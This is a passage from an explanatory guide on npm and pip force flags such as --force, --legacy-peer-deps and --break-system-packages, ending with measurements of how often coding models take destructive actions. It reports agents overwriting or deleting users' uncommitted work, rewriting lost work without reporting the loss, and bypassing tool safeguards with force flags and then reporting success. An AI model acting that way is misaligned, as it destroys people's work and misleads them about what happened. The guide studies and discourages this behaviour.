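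The agent made matters worse by immediately rewriting the lost work instead of reporting the loss. The staff advised trying recovery soon, because new edits can overwrite what is left of the old ones. They suggested checking `git stash list` and `git fsck --lost-found`, then the editor's Timeline view, which stores file snapshots outside Git. They considered Timeline the best chance of recovering the policy files.

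## When npm cannot resolve dependencies: --force and --legacy-peer-deps

Unlike a hard Git reset, which destroys work immediately, a forced npm install adds the packages and usually leaves the project able to start. A person or agent who checks only that the install finished will count it as a success, even if the program later fails when it uses the mismatched library.

### How npm arranges packages

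npm installs packages into a folder called `node_modules`. When code loads a package by name, Node.js searches the nearest `node_modules` folder and then the ones above it. npm therefore places each package as high as it can, so that everything below can share one copy. It adds a private copy lower down when two packages need different versions.

In an example from npm's documentation, project A depends on B and C. B needs version 1 of a package called D, and C needs version 2. npm produces this tree:

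```
A
+-- B
+-- C
|   `-- D@2
+-- D@1
```

B loads version 1 from the top level, C loads its private copy of version 2, and neither interferes with the other.

A library has to share its peer dependencies with the project, so npm can't give it a separate copy. npm's *Install Peer Dependencies*, the proposal behind the current rules, requires the version to fall within the library's stated range and the copy to sit outside the library's own folder. If a project needs React 18 and a library accepts only React 17, npm can't satisfy both by putting a second React under the library.

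### What changed in npm 7

npm versions 3 to 6 didn't install peer dependencies. They printed a warning if one was missing or had the wrong version, and carried on. According to the proposal, users often mistook the warning for a fault and reported it to the library's maintainers, some of whom responded by deleting the peer dependency, and the version check with it.

Those versions also built trees that broke peer dependencies. The proposal describes a project that used React 15 and a testing tool called tap. tap needed React 16 and ink, a library with React 16 as a peer dependency. npm kept React 16 inside tap's folder but moved ink to the top level, where ink loaded React 15.

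npm 7, which GitHub's *Presenting v7.0.0 of the npm CLI* (2020) announced that October, installs peer dependencies automatically and stops at conflicts it can't resolve. While the version was still in beta, npm argued that a mistake in this part of the tree can cause a production fault that is very hard to debug. It also warned that some projects would stop installing, because for years they had relied on npm not checking.

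The maintainers soon softened the rule. isaacs (2020), in *Add strictPeerDeps, override ERESOLVE if not true*, wrote that `--force` fixed the overwhelming majority of these errors, so npm might as well do the same by default and print a warning. A month later, isaacs's *Update peerDep conflict resolution logic* (2020) limited this to conflicts that the project itself doesn't cause. For a conflict deep in the tree, npm now uses the version required by the nearest ordinary dependency. Teams that want an error there too can set `--strict-peer-deps`.

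npm has already overridden most other conflicts, so an `ERESOLVE` error usually concerns something the project itself specifies and can change. Whether npm reports a conflict also depends on the npm version. GitHub's *[BUG] npm 8.x allows incorrect peer dependencies with no warning nor error* describes a project with React 18.0.0 and a local package that required `^17.0.2`. npm 8 installed it silently, but npm 9 reported an error.

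npm 12 came out in July 2026 and still has both flags. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. A package that has to compile code during installation may therefore install and then fail to work, which someone could mistake for a version conflict. `--force` is unlikely to help, since npm's list of the protections it removes doesn't include install scripts. The command `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` lists the scripts waiting for a decision. npm 12 also has a force flag for this check, `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`, which npm strongly discourages.

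### Reading an ERESOLVE error

Suppose a project called `shop` uses React 18.2.0, and a developer tries to add `grid-kit`, an invented library of tables that accepts only `^17.0.0`. npm prints the following, shown here without the `npm error` prefix on each line or the closing advice about flags:

```
ERESOLVE unable to resolve dependency tree

While resolving: shop@1.0.0
Found: react@18.2.0
node_modules/react
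  react@"18.2.0" from the root project

Could not resolve dependency:
peer react@"^17.0.0" from grid-kit@2.1.0
node_modules/grid-kit
  grid-kit@"*" from the root project
```

The **While resolving** line shows the package whose dependencies npm was working on, which here is the project itself. If it showed another package, the conflict would be further down the dependency tree.

**Found** gives the version npm had already chosen, and the indented lines below it show which packages require it, not which ones caused the conflict. In a real error shown in Kiwix's copy of a Stack Overflow answer, the list under React 17.0.1 includes a testing library that accepts any version from 16 upwards, so it had no part in the conflict.

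**Could not resolve dependency** gives the requirement that failed. The word `peer` shows that `grid-kit` needs the project to supply React. The lines below it show why npm was installing `grid-kit`, and the `"*"` means the developer asked for it without naming a version.

Some errors also have a part headed **Conflicting peer dependency**. In an error posted on HackMD, this part lists version 6.8.0 of ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. One of the project's plugins accepted only ESLint versions below 7, so 6.8.0 would have suited it. Installing 6.8.0 could break the other packages that need a newer ESLint, though, so the listing isn't a recommendation. The same error shortens its list of those packages to "11 more", so the printed message may not name every package involved.

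The error message is meant to give developers enough information to make an informed decision, as isaacs explained in *Refactor and explain ERESOLVE conflicts*. The message in the example is sufficient. It shows that `shop` and `grid-kit` require incompatible versions of React and that no third package is involved, so the developer has only a few things to try.

### Five responses to the same conflict

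To show how the flags differ, suppose `grid-kit` has a second peer dependency, a date library called `date-fns`, which `shop` doesn't have yet. Suppose also that a newer release, `grid-kit` 3.0.0, accepts React 18.

| Response | What npm installs | What the lockfile records | What can fail at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain install | Nothing | No change | Nothing new |
| `--legacy-peer-deps` | `grid-kit` 2.1.0, without `date-fns` | The versions, but not the flag | Anything that needs `date-fns` or React 17's behaviour |
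| `--force` | `grid-kit` 2.1.0 and `date-fns` | The versions, but not the flag | Anything that needs React 17's behaviour |
| Upgrade to `grid-kit` 3.0.0 | `grid-kit` 3.0.0 and `date-fns` | The new version and its wider range | Code written for `grid-kit` 2 |
| `overrides` entry | `grid-kit` 2.1.0 and `date-fns` | The versions; the exception is in `package.json` | Anything that needs React 17's behaviour |

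React stays at 18.2.0 in every row. A plain install is the only option that leaves the project without the library and the only one that can't introduce a fault.

With either flag or the override, the same `grid-kit` code runs against the same React. It may work, or it may depend on something that changed between React 17 and 18. For example, React 18 can group state updates that React 17 applied one at a time. A table that updates its state in a timer and immediately measures its height could then measure the old layout. The install, the build and the first page load would all succeed, but the table would be the wrong height on one screen.

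The override looks like this in `package.json`:

```json
"overrides": {
  "grid-kit": {
    "react": "$react"
  }
}
```

`$react` stands for the version of React that the project itself requires. Relay's record of a similar fix uses the same form. The entry applies only to `grid-kit` and the packages below it in the dependency tree, so npm still reports a conflict between React and any other library.

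A broader entry, such as `"react": "18.2.0"` directly under `overrides`, is riskier because it applies to every package in the tree, including any added later. npm's *package.json* allows this entry because it matches the project's own requirement exactly. If an agent writes `"react": "17.0.2"` instead, the entry contradicts that requirement and npm stops with an `EOVERRIDE` error.

Overrides don't always resolve the error. In the GitHub thread *New Override feature not working for nested peer dependencies*, a user with React 17 found that an override didn't resolve a conflict with react-lottie, an animation library limited to React 16, and others reported the same problem. These reports date from npm 8, when the feature was new. An agent that has this problem now should check the override syntax and the npm version before resorting to a flag.

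### How the two flags differ

Because `--legacy-peer-deps` ignores peer dependencies altogether, npm neither checks their versions nor installs missing ones.

With `--force`, npm still installs peer dependencies and looks for a version that fits. If it finds none, it makes what isaacs called a "best guess" and continues. The flag also removes unrelated protections, such as the check on Node.js versions, so a single retry can bypass both the dependency conflict and a second problem the developer has not read about.

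`--legacy-peer-deps` switches off only one kind of check, but does so for every package. `--force` handles peer dependencies better but also affects other things, so neither flag is milder in every respect. FixDevs recommends trying `--legacy-peer-deps` first, but in the example that would leave `shop` without `date-fns`.

Part of the confusion comes from npm's documentation. The description of `npm install` presents `--force` only as a way to download packages again when a local copy exists, while the configuration page lists the protections the flag removes. Someone who reads only about `npm install` could reasonably conclude that the flag clears a faulty download.

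Some tutorials add to the confusion about `--legacy-peer-deps`. Hashnode Hub's *Understanding the Difference Between npm install --legacy-peer-deps vs --force* presents it as a safe workaround, although npm advises against using it. lzwjava's *Understanding npm --legacy-peer-deps flag*, a page labelled as AI-generated, claims that the flag installs missing peer dependencies automatically and that newer versions of npm don't, when the reverse is true. A developer who believed this and used the flag to install a missing peer dependency would make npm skip it.

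`--force` doesn't always get past the error. In a GitHub bug report about webpack, a JavaScript bundler, a user followed npm's advice to retry with `--force`. npm printed the same error, with an added line warning that the recommended protections were now disabled.

### What can go wrong after the install

**A missing package** is the easiest failure to recognise. With `--legacy-peer-deps`, the first file in `grid-kit` that loads `date-fns` stops with an error that the module can't be found. If `grid-kit` loads it only when a user opens a date filter, the error may not appear until then. Installing `date-fns` by hand fixes this case, but any other library in the project can be missing a package for the same reason.

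**A second copy of a library** is harder to spot. The copy of React that draws a page also tracks the page's components, so a component that loads a different copy typically fails with an "invalid hook call" error, which doesn't mention npm. `--legacy-peer-deps` can cause this because npm again ignores peer dependencies when it arranges packages, as it did with tap and ink. FixDevs warns that `--force` can also leave duplicate copies. `npm ls react` lists every copy of React in the project and the packages that use each one.

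A later install may fail on the conflict that the flag bypassed. The lockfile doesn't record the flag, so a colleague or build server running a plain `npm install` or `npm ci` can get the original `ERESOLVE` error from a project that works on the first developer's computer. In Expo's *How to add `--legacy-peer-deps` flag to npm install*, a developer with packages split between React 16 and 17 needed the flag locally and then had to find a way to add it to Expo's remote builds. One reply suggested using Node.js 14 instead, which works because it comes with npm 6, and npm 6 doesn't enforce peer dependencies. This has the same effect as the flag but is harder to notice.

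An install can fail this way even when nobody has used a force flag. A user reported on GitHub in 2024 that upgrading a package sometimes made npm override a peer dependency with only a warning, and that the next plain `npm install` then failed on the tree npm had just built. The person who sees an `ERESOLVE` error may not have caused it, and `git log` on the lockfile is a good place to look for the change responsible.

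Going back is easy if the project uses Git and nobody has committed the change:

```
git diff package.json package-lock.json
git restore package.json package-lock.json
npm ci
```

The first command shows what `git restore` will discard, which may include edits unrelated to the install. `npm ci` then deletes `node_modules` and reinstalls the versions recorded in the lockfile.

### Saving the flag in .npmrc

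The usual way to stop later installs from failing is to save the flag in the project's `.npmrc` file:

```
legacy-peer-deps=true
```

Everyone who clones the project now gets the same result, which is better than a lockfile that works on one computer. But the line applies to every package, including ones added later. If a colleague adds a chart library six months later that requires React 19, npm installs it next to React 18.2.0 without an error, so the colleague has no reason to suspect a conflict. If the library needs another package as a peer, npm doesn't install that package.

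The `legacy-peer-deps` setting can also be stored outside the project, where reviewers won't find it. According to npm's documentation, `npm config set` writes to the user's configuration by default, so an option saved that way affects every project on that computer. The developer then never sees a peer conflict that stops everyone else. On a hosting service, the setting may be an environment variable. Gatsby's documentation gives `NPM_CONFIG_LEGACY_PEER_DEPS=true` for its cloud builds, alongside npm's advice against using the option.

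A developer can run `npm config get legacy-peer-deps` inside the project to see whether the setting is active. A command-line option overrides every saved setting, so `npm install --legacy-peer-deps=false` restores the peer dependency check for that one command.

`npm ls --all` checks peer dependencies and marks the missing ones, even in projects that ignore them during installation. npm's developers chose this behavior during the npm 7 beta. A team that inherits a project with `legacy-peer-deps=true` in its `.npmrc` can use the output as a list of repairs to make before deleting that line.

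### npm audit fix --force

`npm audit` checks a project's packages against a database of known security flaws, and `npm audit fix` installs repaired versions within the project's stated version ranges. Adding `--force` lets npm install versions outside those ranges, including new major versions, which may no longer have functions that the project calls.

As with `ERESOLVE`, the habit is to use a flag to remove the warning without asking what it was about. The flaw might be in a tool that runs only on developers' computers and never handles outside data, or in the code that checks passwords, and these call for different responses. A forced major upgrade needs the same testing as any other major upgrade.

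npm's newer settings add another way for the fix to fail. A team can tell npm to avoid versions published in the last few days, as a precaution against malicious releases. If the repaired version is that recent, `npm audit fix` keeps the vulnerable one and exits with an error. npm's advice is to exempt that one package from the waiting period or to relax the setting.

`npm audit fix` also doesn't clean up after a forced install, because it checks for security flaws rather than version mismatches, such as a library running with the wrong version of React.

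### What to try before a flag

The error message has usually identified the two packages that disagree. These commands supply the rest:

```
npm explain react
npm ls react
npm view grid-kit@latest peerDependencies
```

`npm explain` shows why a package is in the project and which packages require it, and `npm ls` shows how many copies of it there are. After a failed install, both describe what was on disk beforehand, so in the example they would show only that `shop` requires React 18.2.0. They are more useful when the conflict involves a package that nobody on the team remembers adding.

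The third command looks up in the registry which versions of React the newest `grid-kit` accepts. If it accepts React 18, upgrading `grid-kit` is the best fix and often the quickest. Upgrading resolves the conflict instead of hiding it, and the library's maintainers have presumably tried the combination. If the developer specified an old version, perhaps copied from a tutorial or suggested by a model, leaving out the version number might be enough.

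If no release accepts React 18, the team can look for a different library. Abandoned libraries tend to have this problem, and it will return with the next major version of React. A project that has only just moved to React 18 could also go back to 17 until the library catches up, though this isn't worth doing for a single table.

It makes sense to keep the library and make an exception for it only after these steps, which an agent can go through in a minute or two. Replacing a library or staying on an old version of React is a decision for the user, so the agent should report what it found and ask.

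### When the library's range is out of date

The best argument for the flags is that stated version ranges are often wrong. npm advises library authors to assume that only a new major version of the host package will break their library. An author who follows this advice in 2021 writes `^17.0.0`, which excludes React 18 before its release. The range reflects what the author had tested at the time and is not evidence that React 18 causes a problem.

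Users made this point while npm 7 was still in beta. In a GitHub discussion of the proposal, KilianKilmister supported the new rules but listed overly cautious upper limits among the main problems with peer dependencies. isaacs's remark about the overwhelming majority of errors also suggests this, but it is one maintainer's impression and concerns whether the install succeeds, not whether the program then works.

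Sometimes the people affected can't correct the range. GitHub's *[BUG] ERESOLVE unable to resolve dependency tree with conflicting deep peerDependencies* concerns an adapter for testing React 17 that depended on a helper package limited to React 16, so no React version could satisfy both. The person who reported it maintained neither package and was distributing a starter project whose users would all have needed the flag.

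If the range is out of date and the project's tests pass with the newer version, going ahead is reasonable. A good way to find out is to install with `--force` on a new branch, run the tests and try the library by hand, then keep the result or delete the branch. The flag is less suitable as a permanent arrangement because it leaves no record of which library was the exception or why.

npm 12 has a better place for that record. A field in `package.json` called `packageExtensions` lets a project correct another package's stated requirements:

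```json
"packageExtensions": {
  "grid-kit@2.1.0": {
    "peerDependencies": {
      "react": "^17.0.0 || ^18.0.0"
    }
  }
}
```

This replaces the range for version 2.1.0 only. If `shop` later moves to another version of `grid-kit`, npm uses the published range again. The lockfile records the correction, and `npm explain` and `npm ls` display it. manzoorwanijk, who proposed the field, argued that a plain declaration like this is easier to check and audit than a script. npm 12 also accepts a script in a file called `.npm-extension` for repairs too complicated for a declaration, but npm recommends the declaration for simple cases.

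On older versions of npm, an override limited to one library has much the same effect. loke.dev's *npm overrides dependency hell guide* recommends overrides but adds that an install may still report problems afterwards, and that running `npm install --force` once or deleting the lockfile can fix this. Deleting the lockfile is drastic because npm then chooses versions again for every package in the project, so fixing one table could bring in dozens of unrelated updates.

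Neither a corrected range nor an override changes the library's code. If `grid-kit` calls a function that React 18 no longer has, it fails just as it would after a forced install, but npm no longer gives a warning. Replacing `--force` with an override improves the record, but the program is no safer until someone tests it.

The tests have to use the library, because a suite that checks only prices and discounts passes whether or not the table works. For `grid-kit`, a useful test would draw a table in a real browser, sort it, open the date filter and check the browser's console for errors. If the project has no such test, ten minutes of clicking through the affected pages is a fair substitute, and a comment in the pull request can list the pages checked.

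## When pip declines to change the system Python: --break-system-packages

npm's `ERESOLVE` error is about versions, but pip's `externally-managed-environment` error is about location. The package may be perfectly compatible with everything else on the machine. pip stops because the Python it would change belongs to the operating system. Someone who mistakes this for a dependency conflict can try one version number after another and get the same error every time. `--break-system-packages` makes pip install there anyway, but it doesn't resolve any conflict between versions.

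### What pip checks, and why

On Debian, Fedora and many other Linux distributions, users and the system's Python tools share the same `python3`. *PEP 668*, the 2021 proposal behind pip's check, explains that those tools can therefore load whatever a user installs with pip, including a newer library that doesn't work with them. For example, a `pip install` can break `dnf`, the Fedora package manager the user would need for the repair.

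Trying to undo the damage can make it worse. `sudo pip uninstall` may delete files that came with the operating system, and so can an upgrade, because pip removes the old version of a package when it installs the new one. The proposal warns that the remaining software may then be unable to repair the machine.

An `EXTERNALLY-MANAGED` marker file, which Debian 13 keeps in `/usr/lib/python3.13`, stops pip from changing the system Python. The file can also contain advice from the distribution, which pip prints as part of the error. Debian's advice is to use `apt`, a virtual environment or pipx, which installs each Python program in its own environment. pip then adds a note that names `--break-system-packages`, so a coding agent that reads the error also sees how to override it.

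The second remedy limits the damage when someone overrides the check. pip should change or delete files only in the directories where it installs packages. Debian and Fedora keep pip's packages under `/usr/local` and their own under `/usr`, so a forced install should leave the distribution's files alone. It can still hide them, which the proposal calls shadowing, because Python looks in `/usr/local` first.

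Debian adopted the marker in 2023. In *stable NEWS*, Rivera (2023) warned Debian users that running pip as root with the flag could break their system. Other distributions were slower to adopt it. According to *Python:Externally managed*, openSUSE turns the marker on in Tumbleweed, its continuously updated edition, but leaves it off in Leap, its stable edition, because so many users and containers rely on running pip directly.

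### A forced install on Debian 13

Suppose a user called Ana has a program called `disk-report`, which she installed with `apt`. It uses version 1.4 of a library called `rowkit`. She asks an agent to install `plotpad`, which needs `rowkit` 2.0 or later. All three names are invented. pip stops at the marker, and the agent tries again from Ana's ordinary account:

```
pip install --break-system-packages plotpad
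```

pip can't write to the system's directories from that account, so it installs `plotpad` and `rowkit` 2.0 in Ana's home directory. Her computer now has two copies of `rowkit`. When a program imports a library, Python searches these directories in order and loads the first copy it finds:

| Order | Directory | What installs there | Copy of `rowkit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `~/.local/lib/python3.13/site-packages` | pip, from Ana's account | 2.0 |
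| 2 | `/usr/local/lib/python3.13/dist-packages` | pip, as root | None |
| 3 | `/usr/lib/python3/dist-packages` | `apt` | 1.4 |

`plotpad` works, and the agent reports success. A week later Ana runs `disk-report`, which calls a function that `rowkit` 2.0 no longer has:

```
ImportError: cannot import name 'draw_table' from 'rowkit'
(/home/ana/.local/lib/python3.13/site-packages/rowkit/__init__.py)
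```

The most useful part of the message is the path in the last line, which shows that a program from `apt` has loaded a library from Ana's home directory. Reinstalling `disk-report` therefore wouldn't help. pip may have given no warning, because it has no information about which library versions the `apt` packages need, as Debian explains in the README that comes with its Python.

If the agent had used `sudo`, pip would have tried to install into the second directory, and `disk-report` would have failed for every user on the machine. pip can also stop at a second error here, because it doesn't have the list of files it needs to uninstall `apt`'s copy. An agent can get past that error by adding a second force flag, `--ignore-installed`, which leaves the old copy in place and installs the new one beside it.

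### Two documented failures

Website owners have had this problem with the program that renews their security certificates. In *Letsencrypt Issue after installing some dependency*, a thread on the forum of the server management tool Virtualmin, the `letsencrypt` command crashed when one of the distribution's libraries tried to import a module called `appengine` from urllib3, a library for web requests. Python had loaded urllib3 2.1.0 from `/usr/local`, and that version doesn't have the module. The output also included a warning that the versions of urllib3 and another library might not be supported.

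A user of Certbot, the program behind that command, reported the same failure in *Certbot Error* after installing Certbot with `apt`. One helper pointed out that Certbot doesn't load `appengine`, so the fault had to be elsewhere in the machine's Python packages. Another suggested removing Certbot and installing it as a snap, a package format that includes a program's dependencies.

Both machines ran Python 3.8, from before Debian and Ubuntu adopted the marker, so neither user needed the flag. The cases show what the check is meant to prevent, but not how often the flag causes trouble.

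The error can also be much harder to understand. In *Installation of YOLO creates problems with DroneKit-Python Flight Scripts on Raspberry Pi*, the system's camera library stopped with the message "numpy.dtype size changed". This suggests that compiled code the library depends on was built for a different version of NumPy, a numerical library, than the one Python had loaded. The wording gives a beginner no reason to suspect pip.

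### Does a per-user install need the same check?

The check also blocks `pip install --user`, which writes only to the user's home directory. Jung (2023), in *Bug#1049962*, complained that Debian's error message discussed system-wide installation when he was trying to install something for himself. Rivera, who maintained the package, agreed that the README was unclear and proposed a change. Debian's README now explains, in a section on home directories, that the block protects the user's ability to run the system's Python programs.

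That is a smaller danger than a broken machine. In Ana's case, `sudo disk-report` would normally still work, because root has a different home directory. A commenter in the *PEP 668* discussion thread argued on these grounds that only privileged users should need the flag. The commenter installs packages only as an ordinary user and runs system commands only as a privileged one, so the packages never affect the commands. This works for anyone who keeps to it, but most people run at least some of the system's Python programs from their own account.

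Brennan (2025), in *Break my System, Please!*, argues more broadly against the check, which he thinks replaces a possible error with a certain one. He uses Arch Linux, which ships very recent packages, so a slightly newer dependency is unlikely to break anything. He also points out that Python has long had a `-s` option that ignores packages in the user's home directory. Distributions could add it to the first line of their own scripts instead of changing pip.

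The `-s` option would have prevented Ana's failure, though not the certificate failure, where the newer library was under `/usr/local`. It would also stop system programs from loading user-installed add-ons, a feature Brennan says he likes and uses. *PEP 668* considered the more general idea of making system programs ignore locally installed packages, but deferred it for a similar reason. Fedora had already tried this but reverted the change because it broke Fedora's package manager.

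Brennan's argument is strongest for a developer who knows where pip installs packages and accepts the risk, and weaker when an agent decides for a user who has never heard of `site-packages` and will see any failure long after the session has ended.

### Where to install instead

The right alternative depends on what the package is for. Code that belongs to a project should go in a virtual environment:

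```
python3 -m venv .venv
.venv/bin/python -m pip install plotpad
```

On Debian, the first command needs the `python3-venv` package. Many tutorials activate the environment with `source .venv/bin/activate` and then run plain `pip`. Some agents start a new shell for each command, so the activation is lost and the next `pip install` fails with the original error. Running the environment's Python by its path avoids this.

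uv, a newer package manager, can set up the project and its environment together. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to fix the "externally-managed-environment" error* gives the commands as `uv init my-project`, then `uv add requests` from inside the new folder.

A command-line program used across projects, such as the code formatter Black, can be installed with `pipx install black` or `uv tool install black`. Either command gives the program its own environment and makes it available everywhere. pipx itself should come from `apt`, since installing it with pip would trigger the same check.

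If the system itself needs the package, such as for an administrator's script that runs under `/usr/bin/python3`, the best choice is the distribution's version, installed with a command like `sudo apt install python3-requests`. It may be older than pip's version, but `apt` keeps it compatible with the other packages it manages.

### Finding and removing a forced package

Ana can check which copy of the library Python loads, and whether the one in her home directory is to blame:

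```
python3 -c "import rowkit; print(rowkit.__file__)"
python3 -s /usr/bin/disk-report
```

If the second command works, the problem is in her home directory. `pip list --user` lists everything pip has installed there, and `pip list --path /usr/local/lib/python3.13/dist-packages` lists the packages that someone installed as root.

The marker blocks removal as well as installation, so even the clean-up needs the force flag:

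```
pip uninstall --break-system-packages plotpad rowkit
```

pip lists the files it is about to delete and asks for confirmation. Ana should check that they are all in her home directory, and an agent shouldn't add `-y` to skip the question. This is particularly important with `sudo`, or if she runs the command twice, because after the first removal the only copy of `rowkit` left is the one from `apt`. If someone has already deleted the distribution's files, `sudo apt install --reinstall` with the package's name should restore them, as long as `apt` still works.

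Removing the newer copy is usually enough, because the older one is still installed. In *Using ultralytics with ROS2 Humble*, a developer's robot program needed the older of two installed copies of NumPy, and deleting the newer one fixed it. But Ana's `plotpad` needs `rowkit` 2.0, so she removes both and reinstalls `plotpad` in a virtual environment.

### When the flag is reasonable

`--break-system-packages` is easiest to defend in containers. A container usually runs one application, and if a forced install breaks something, the team can correct the Dockerfile and rebuild the image. According to *Fix broken build*, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, added the flag to the pip commands in its image builds so that they would work with a system Python that has the marker.

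*PEP 668* is slightly inconsistent about containers. It accepts that the risk is lower there and says that base image builders may want to leave out the marker file, but then recommends that distributions keep it in their official images. It still favors a virtual environment, since the application may call system commands written in Python. Docker's official `python` image avoids the problem because its Python is separate from the operating system's, as PythonSpeed explains.

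The llama.cpp change also notes that the flag dates from 2023 and needs a recent version of pip. A model that adds it to every Dockerfile as a precaution can therefore cause errors on older systems. The Ubuntu security notice *USN-8344-2* lists a pip based on version 22.0.2 for Ubuntu 22.04, where the flag may only produce an unknown-option error. The flag would be unnecessary there anyway, because that release has no marker.

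Robotics developers bypass pip's check for a different reason. ROS, a widely used collection of software for building robots, has a tool called rosdep that installs a project's dependencies through `apt` or pip. ROS's *Pip installation after PEP 668* explains that rosdep treats pip as a second system package manager and has to install its packages globally, as root. Those installs began to fail when Ubuntu adopted the marker. A user in the thread *Rosdep for pip is broken on Jazzy* suggested activating a virtual environment before running rosdep, but ROS's instructions are to bypass the check.

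The third case comes from Debian itself. It packages `llm`, a command-line program for using language models, which people extend with plugins. Its plugin installer runs pip, so the marker blocks it. Beaupré (2024), in *llm for Debian*, tells users to install plugins like this:

```
pip3 install --break-system-packages llm-cmd
```

Debian's `llm` has to be able to load the plugin, so an ordinary virtual environment wouldn't work. Beaupré would prefer Debian to package every plugin, but there are a lot of them, and many depend on software that Debian doesn't have yet. *PEP 668* already mentions this use, by people who want their distribution's version of a program, for its support or security updates, together with a small extension from elsewhere.

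The plugin's dependencies can still shadow Debian's libraries, just as `rowkit` did. The flag is a fair choice for someone who needs Debian's version of `llm`, provided they check what else pip will install. Adding `--dry-run` to the command shows this beforehand. Anyone else could install `llm` with pipx and add the plugins inside its separate environment.

### One command or every later one

The flag affects a single command, and anyone reading the command can see it. Other ways of getting past the check last longer:

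| Method | What it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `--break-system-packages` | One pip command | Until the command finishes |
| `PIP_BREAK_SYSTEM_PACKAGES=1` | Every pip command that receives the variable | Until someone removes it |
| `break-system-packages = true` in `pip.conf` | One user's pip commands, or everyone's | Until someone edits the file |
| Deleting the marker | Every user and every installer that honours it | Until an update restores the file |

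ROS recommends the environment variable and suggests setting it in the user's login profile. This makes rosdep work but also turns off the check whenever the user runs pip for something else. ROS's example for build servers is better because it puts the variable in front of the rosdep command, which limits it to that command. If `sudo` doesn't pass the variable on, ROS suggests a machine-wide `pip.conf`, which turns off the check for every user.

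Sometimes the platform makes the choice for the user. DNAnexus' *Python package installation in Ubuntu 24.04 AEE* describes a cloud platform that sets the variable in advance so that applications written for Ubuntu 20.04 can keep installing packages as before. An agent working there could run a plain `pip install` and change the system Python without seeing an error or typing a force flag.

Geerling, in *How to solve "error*, calls deleting the marker file the easiest solution for his small servers. He gives a task for Ansible, a tool for configuring many machines at once, that deletes the file before any pip installs. He also mentions that Ansible can apply the override to a single install instead. That is the better option on a shared server, because if the file is deleted, the next person to run pip there won't know that the check existed.

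Debian advises people who insist on removing the marker to move it with `dpkg-divert`, which keeps it out of the way after security updates. Its README also describes building a separate Python under `/usr/local`, which it calls a clean option.

### When the versions really do conflict

A real version conflict produces a different error and needs a different fix. If one of a project's libraries requires NumPy below 2 and another requires NumPy 2 or later, pip reports that it can't satisfy both, whether or not it runs in a virtual environment, and `--break-system-packages` doesn't help. A Python environment normally holds only one version of each package, whereas npm can often give each library its own copy of a dependency.

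The developer has to change one of the conflicting requirements. A different release of either library may accept a range of versions that overlaps with the other's. Older releases sometimes need an older version of Python, which uv can install for one project without affecting the system Python. If no combination works, the two libraries have to run in separate environments and exchange data through files or a network connection. pip's `--no-deps` option skips dependencies, which hides the conflict much as npm's `--legacy-peer-deps` does.

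Some apparent conflicts are only missing information. The robot developer with two copies of NumPy believed that Ultralytics, an image recognition library, needed version 2. A reply explained that it didn't, and that pip installs the newest version unless told otherwise. The developer could have stated the limit from the start:

```
pip install ultralytics "numpy<2"
```

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of repair. PLLM uses a language model to identify the packages and versions a Python program needs, tries them in a test environment and returns any error message to the model for another attempt. SMT-LLM uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions. If the solver has all the requirements, it can also prove that no combination works, which repeated guesses from a model can't do. Neither approach helps with the `externally-managed-environment`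 error, which can occur even when the versions are compatible.

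## How often models produce these commands

The most useful figure would be the share of blocked tasks in which a model chooses a force flag, counted separately for each tool and model. A task counts as blocked when Git, npm or pip has rejected a command, or when someone's uncommitted edits are in the way of the model's next step. The second condition is needed because there is often no error before `git reset --hard`.

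Suppose researchers gave a model 1,000 coding tasks and the tools blocked 100 of them. The numbers here are invented:

| Tool | Blocked tasks | Force flag used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Git | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| pip | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All three | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The model used a force flag in 3% of all its tasks, which seems careful, but it did so in almost half of its npm conflicts. To find out how much of this was habit, the researchers would also have to read the logs and count how often the model retried with the flag before looking into the conflict.

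Searching public repositories for force flags can't produce such a table. A search would find `--legacy-peer-deps` in a Dockerfile or an `.npmrc` file, but it wouldn't show who or what wrote the line, and a forced push or a hard reset leaves no command in the repository. Agent transcripts are a better source, provided they include the sessions in which the model handled the conflict properly, because calculating a rate requires counting those sessions too.

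OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of related behaviour, mostly whether a model destroys work or gets around a restriction, whatever method it uses. OpenAI lists `git reset --hard` and `push --force` among the dangers it considers but reports no rate for either command.

### OpenAI's test with a user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) describes a new destructive-action evaluation, which tests whether a model deletes or overwrites work without authorization. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and built the evaluation to check whether the training had worked.

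OpenAI doesn't say how much more likely the destructive actions were, but the finding means that no single rate can describe a model. An agent working alone in a fresh clone may almost never discard anything, while the same agent does so more often in a directory where a developer is also editing files. Rates measured when agents work alone would understate the risk to people who share a directory with one.

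In the test, the agent has an ordinary coding task in a directory containing changes that it didn't make and has to leave alone. The scores below run from 0 to 1 (higher is better) and come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the three versions of GPT-5.6, with Sol the most capable.

| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
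|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.73 |

Comparing scores only within a column is safest. GPT-5.2-Codex has the same score in December and April, so the test may not have changed much between those dates. By July, GPT-5.5's score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.88, and OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and can differ from its earlier ones.

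The models in the July column may not have been tested with the same instructions. OpenAI tested and released its earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting files, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. If GPT-5.5 still had those instructions in the July test, they account for part of its lead over Sol. The comparison is fair either way for someone using the products as shipped.

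If the scores are shares of test runs, Sol overwrote or deleted something it should have kept in about 17% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 12%. OpenAI had planted work that the agent could damage in these tests. Most coding sessions contain no such trap, so the everyday rate should be much lower.

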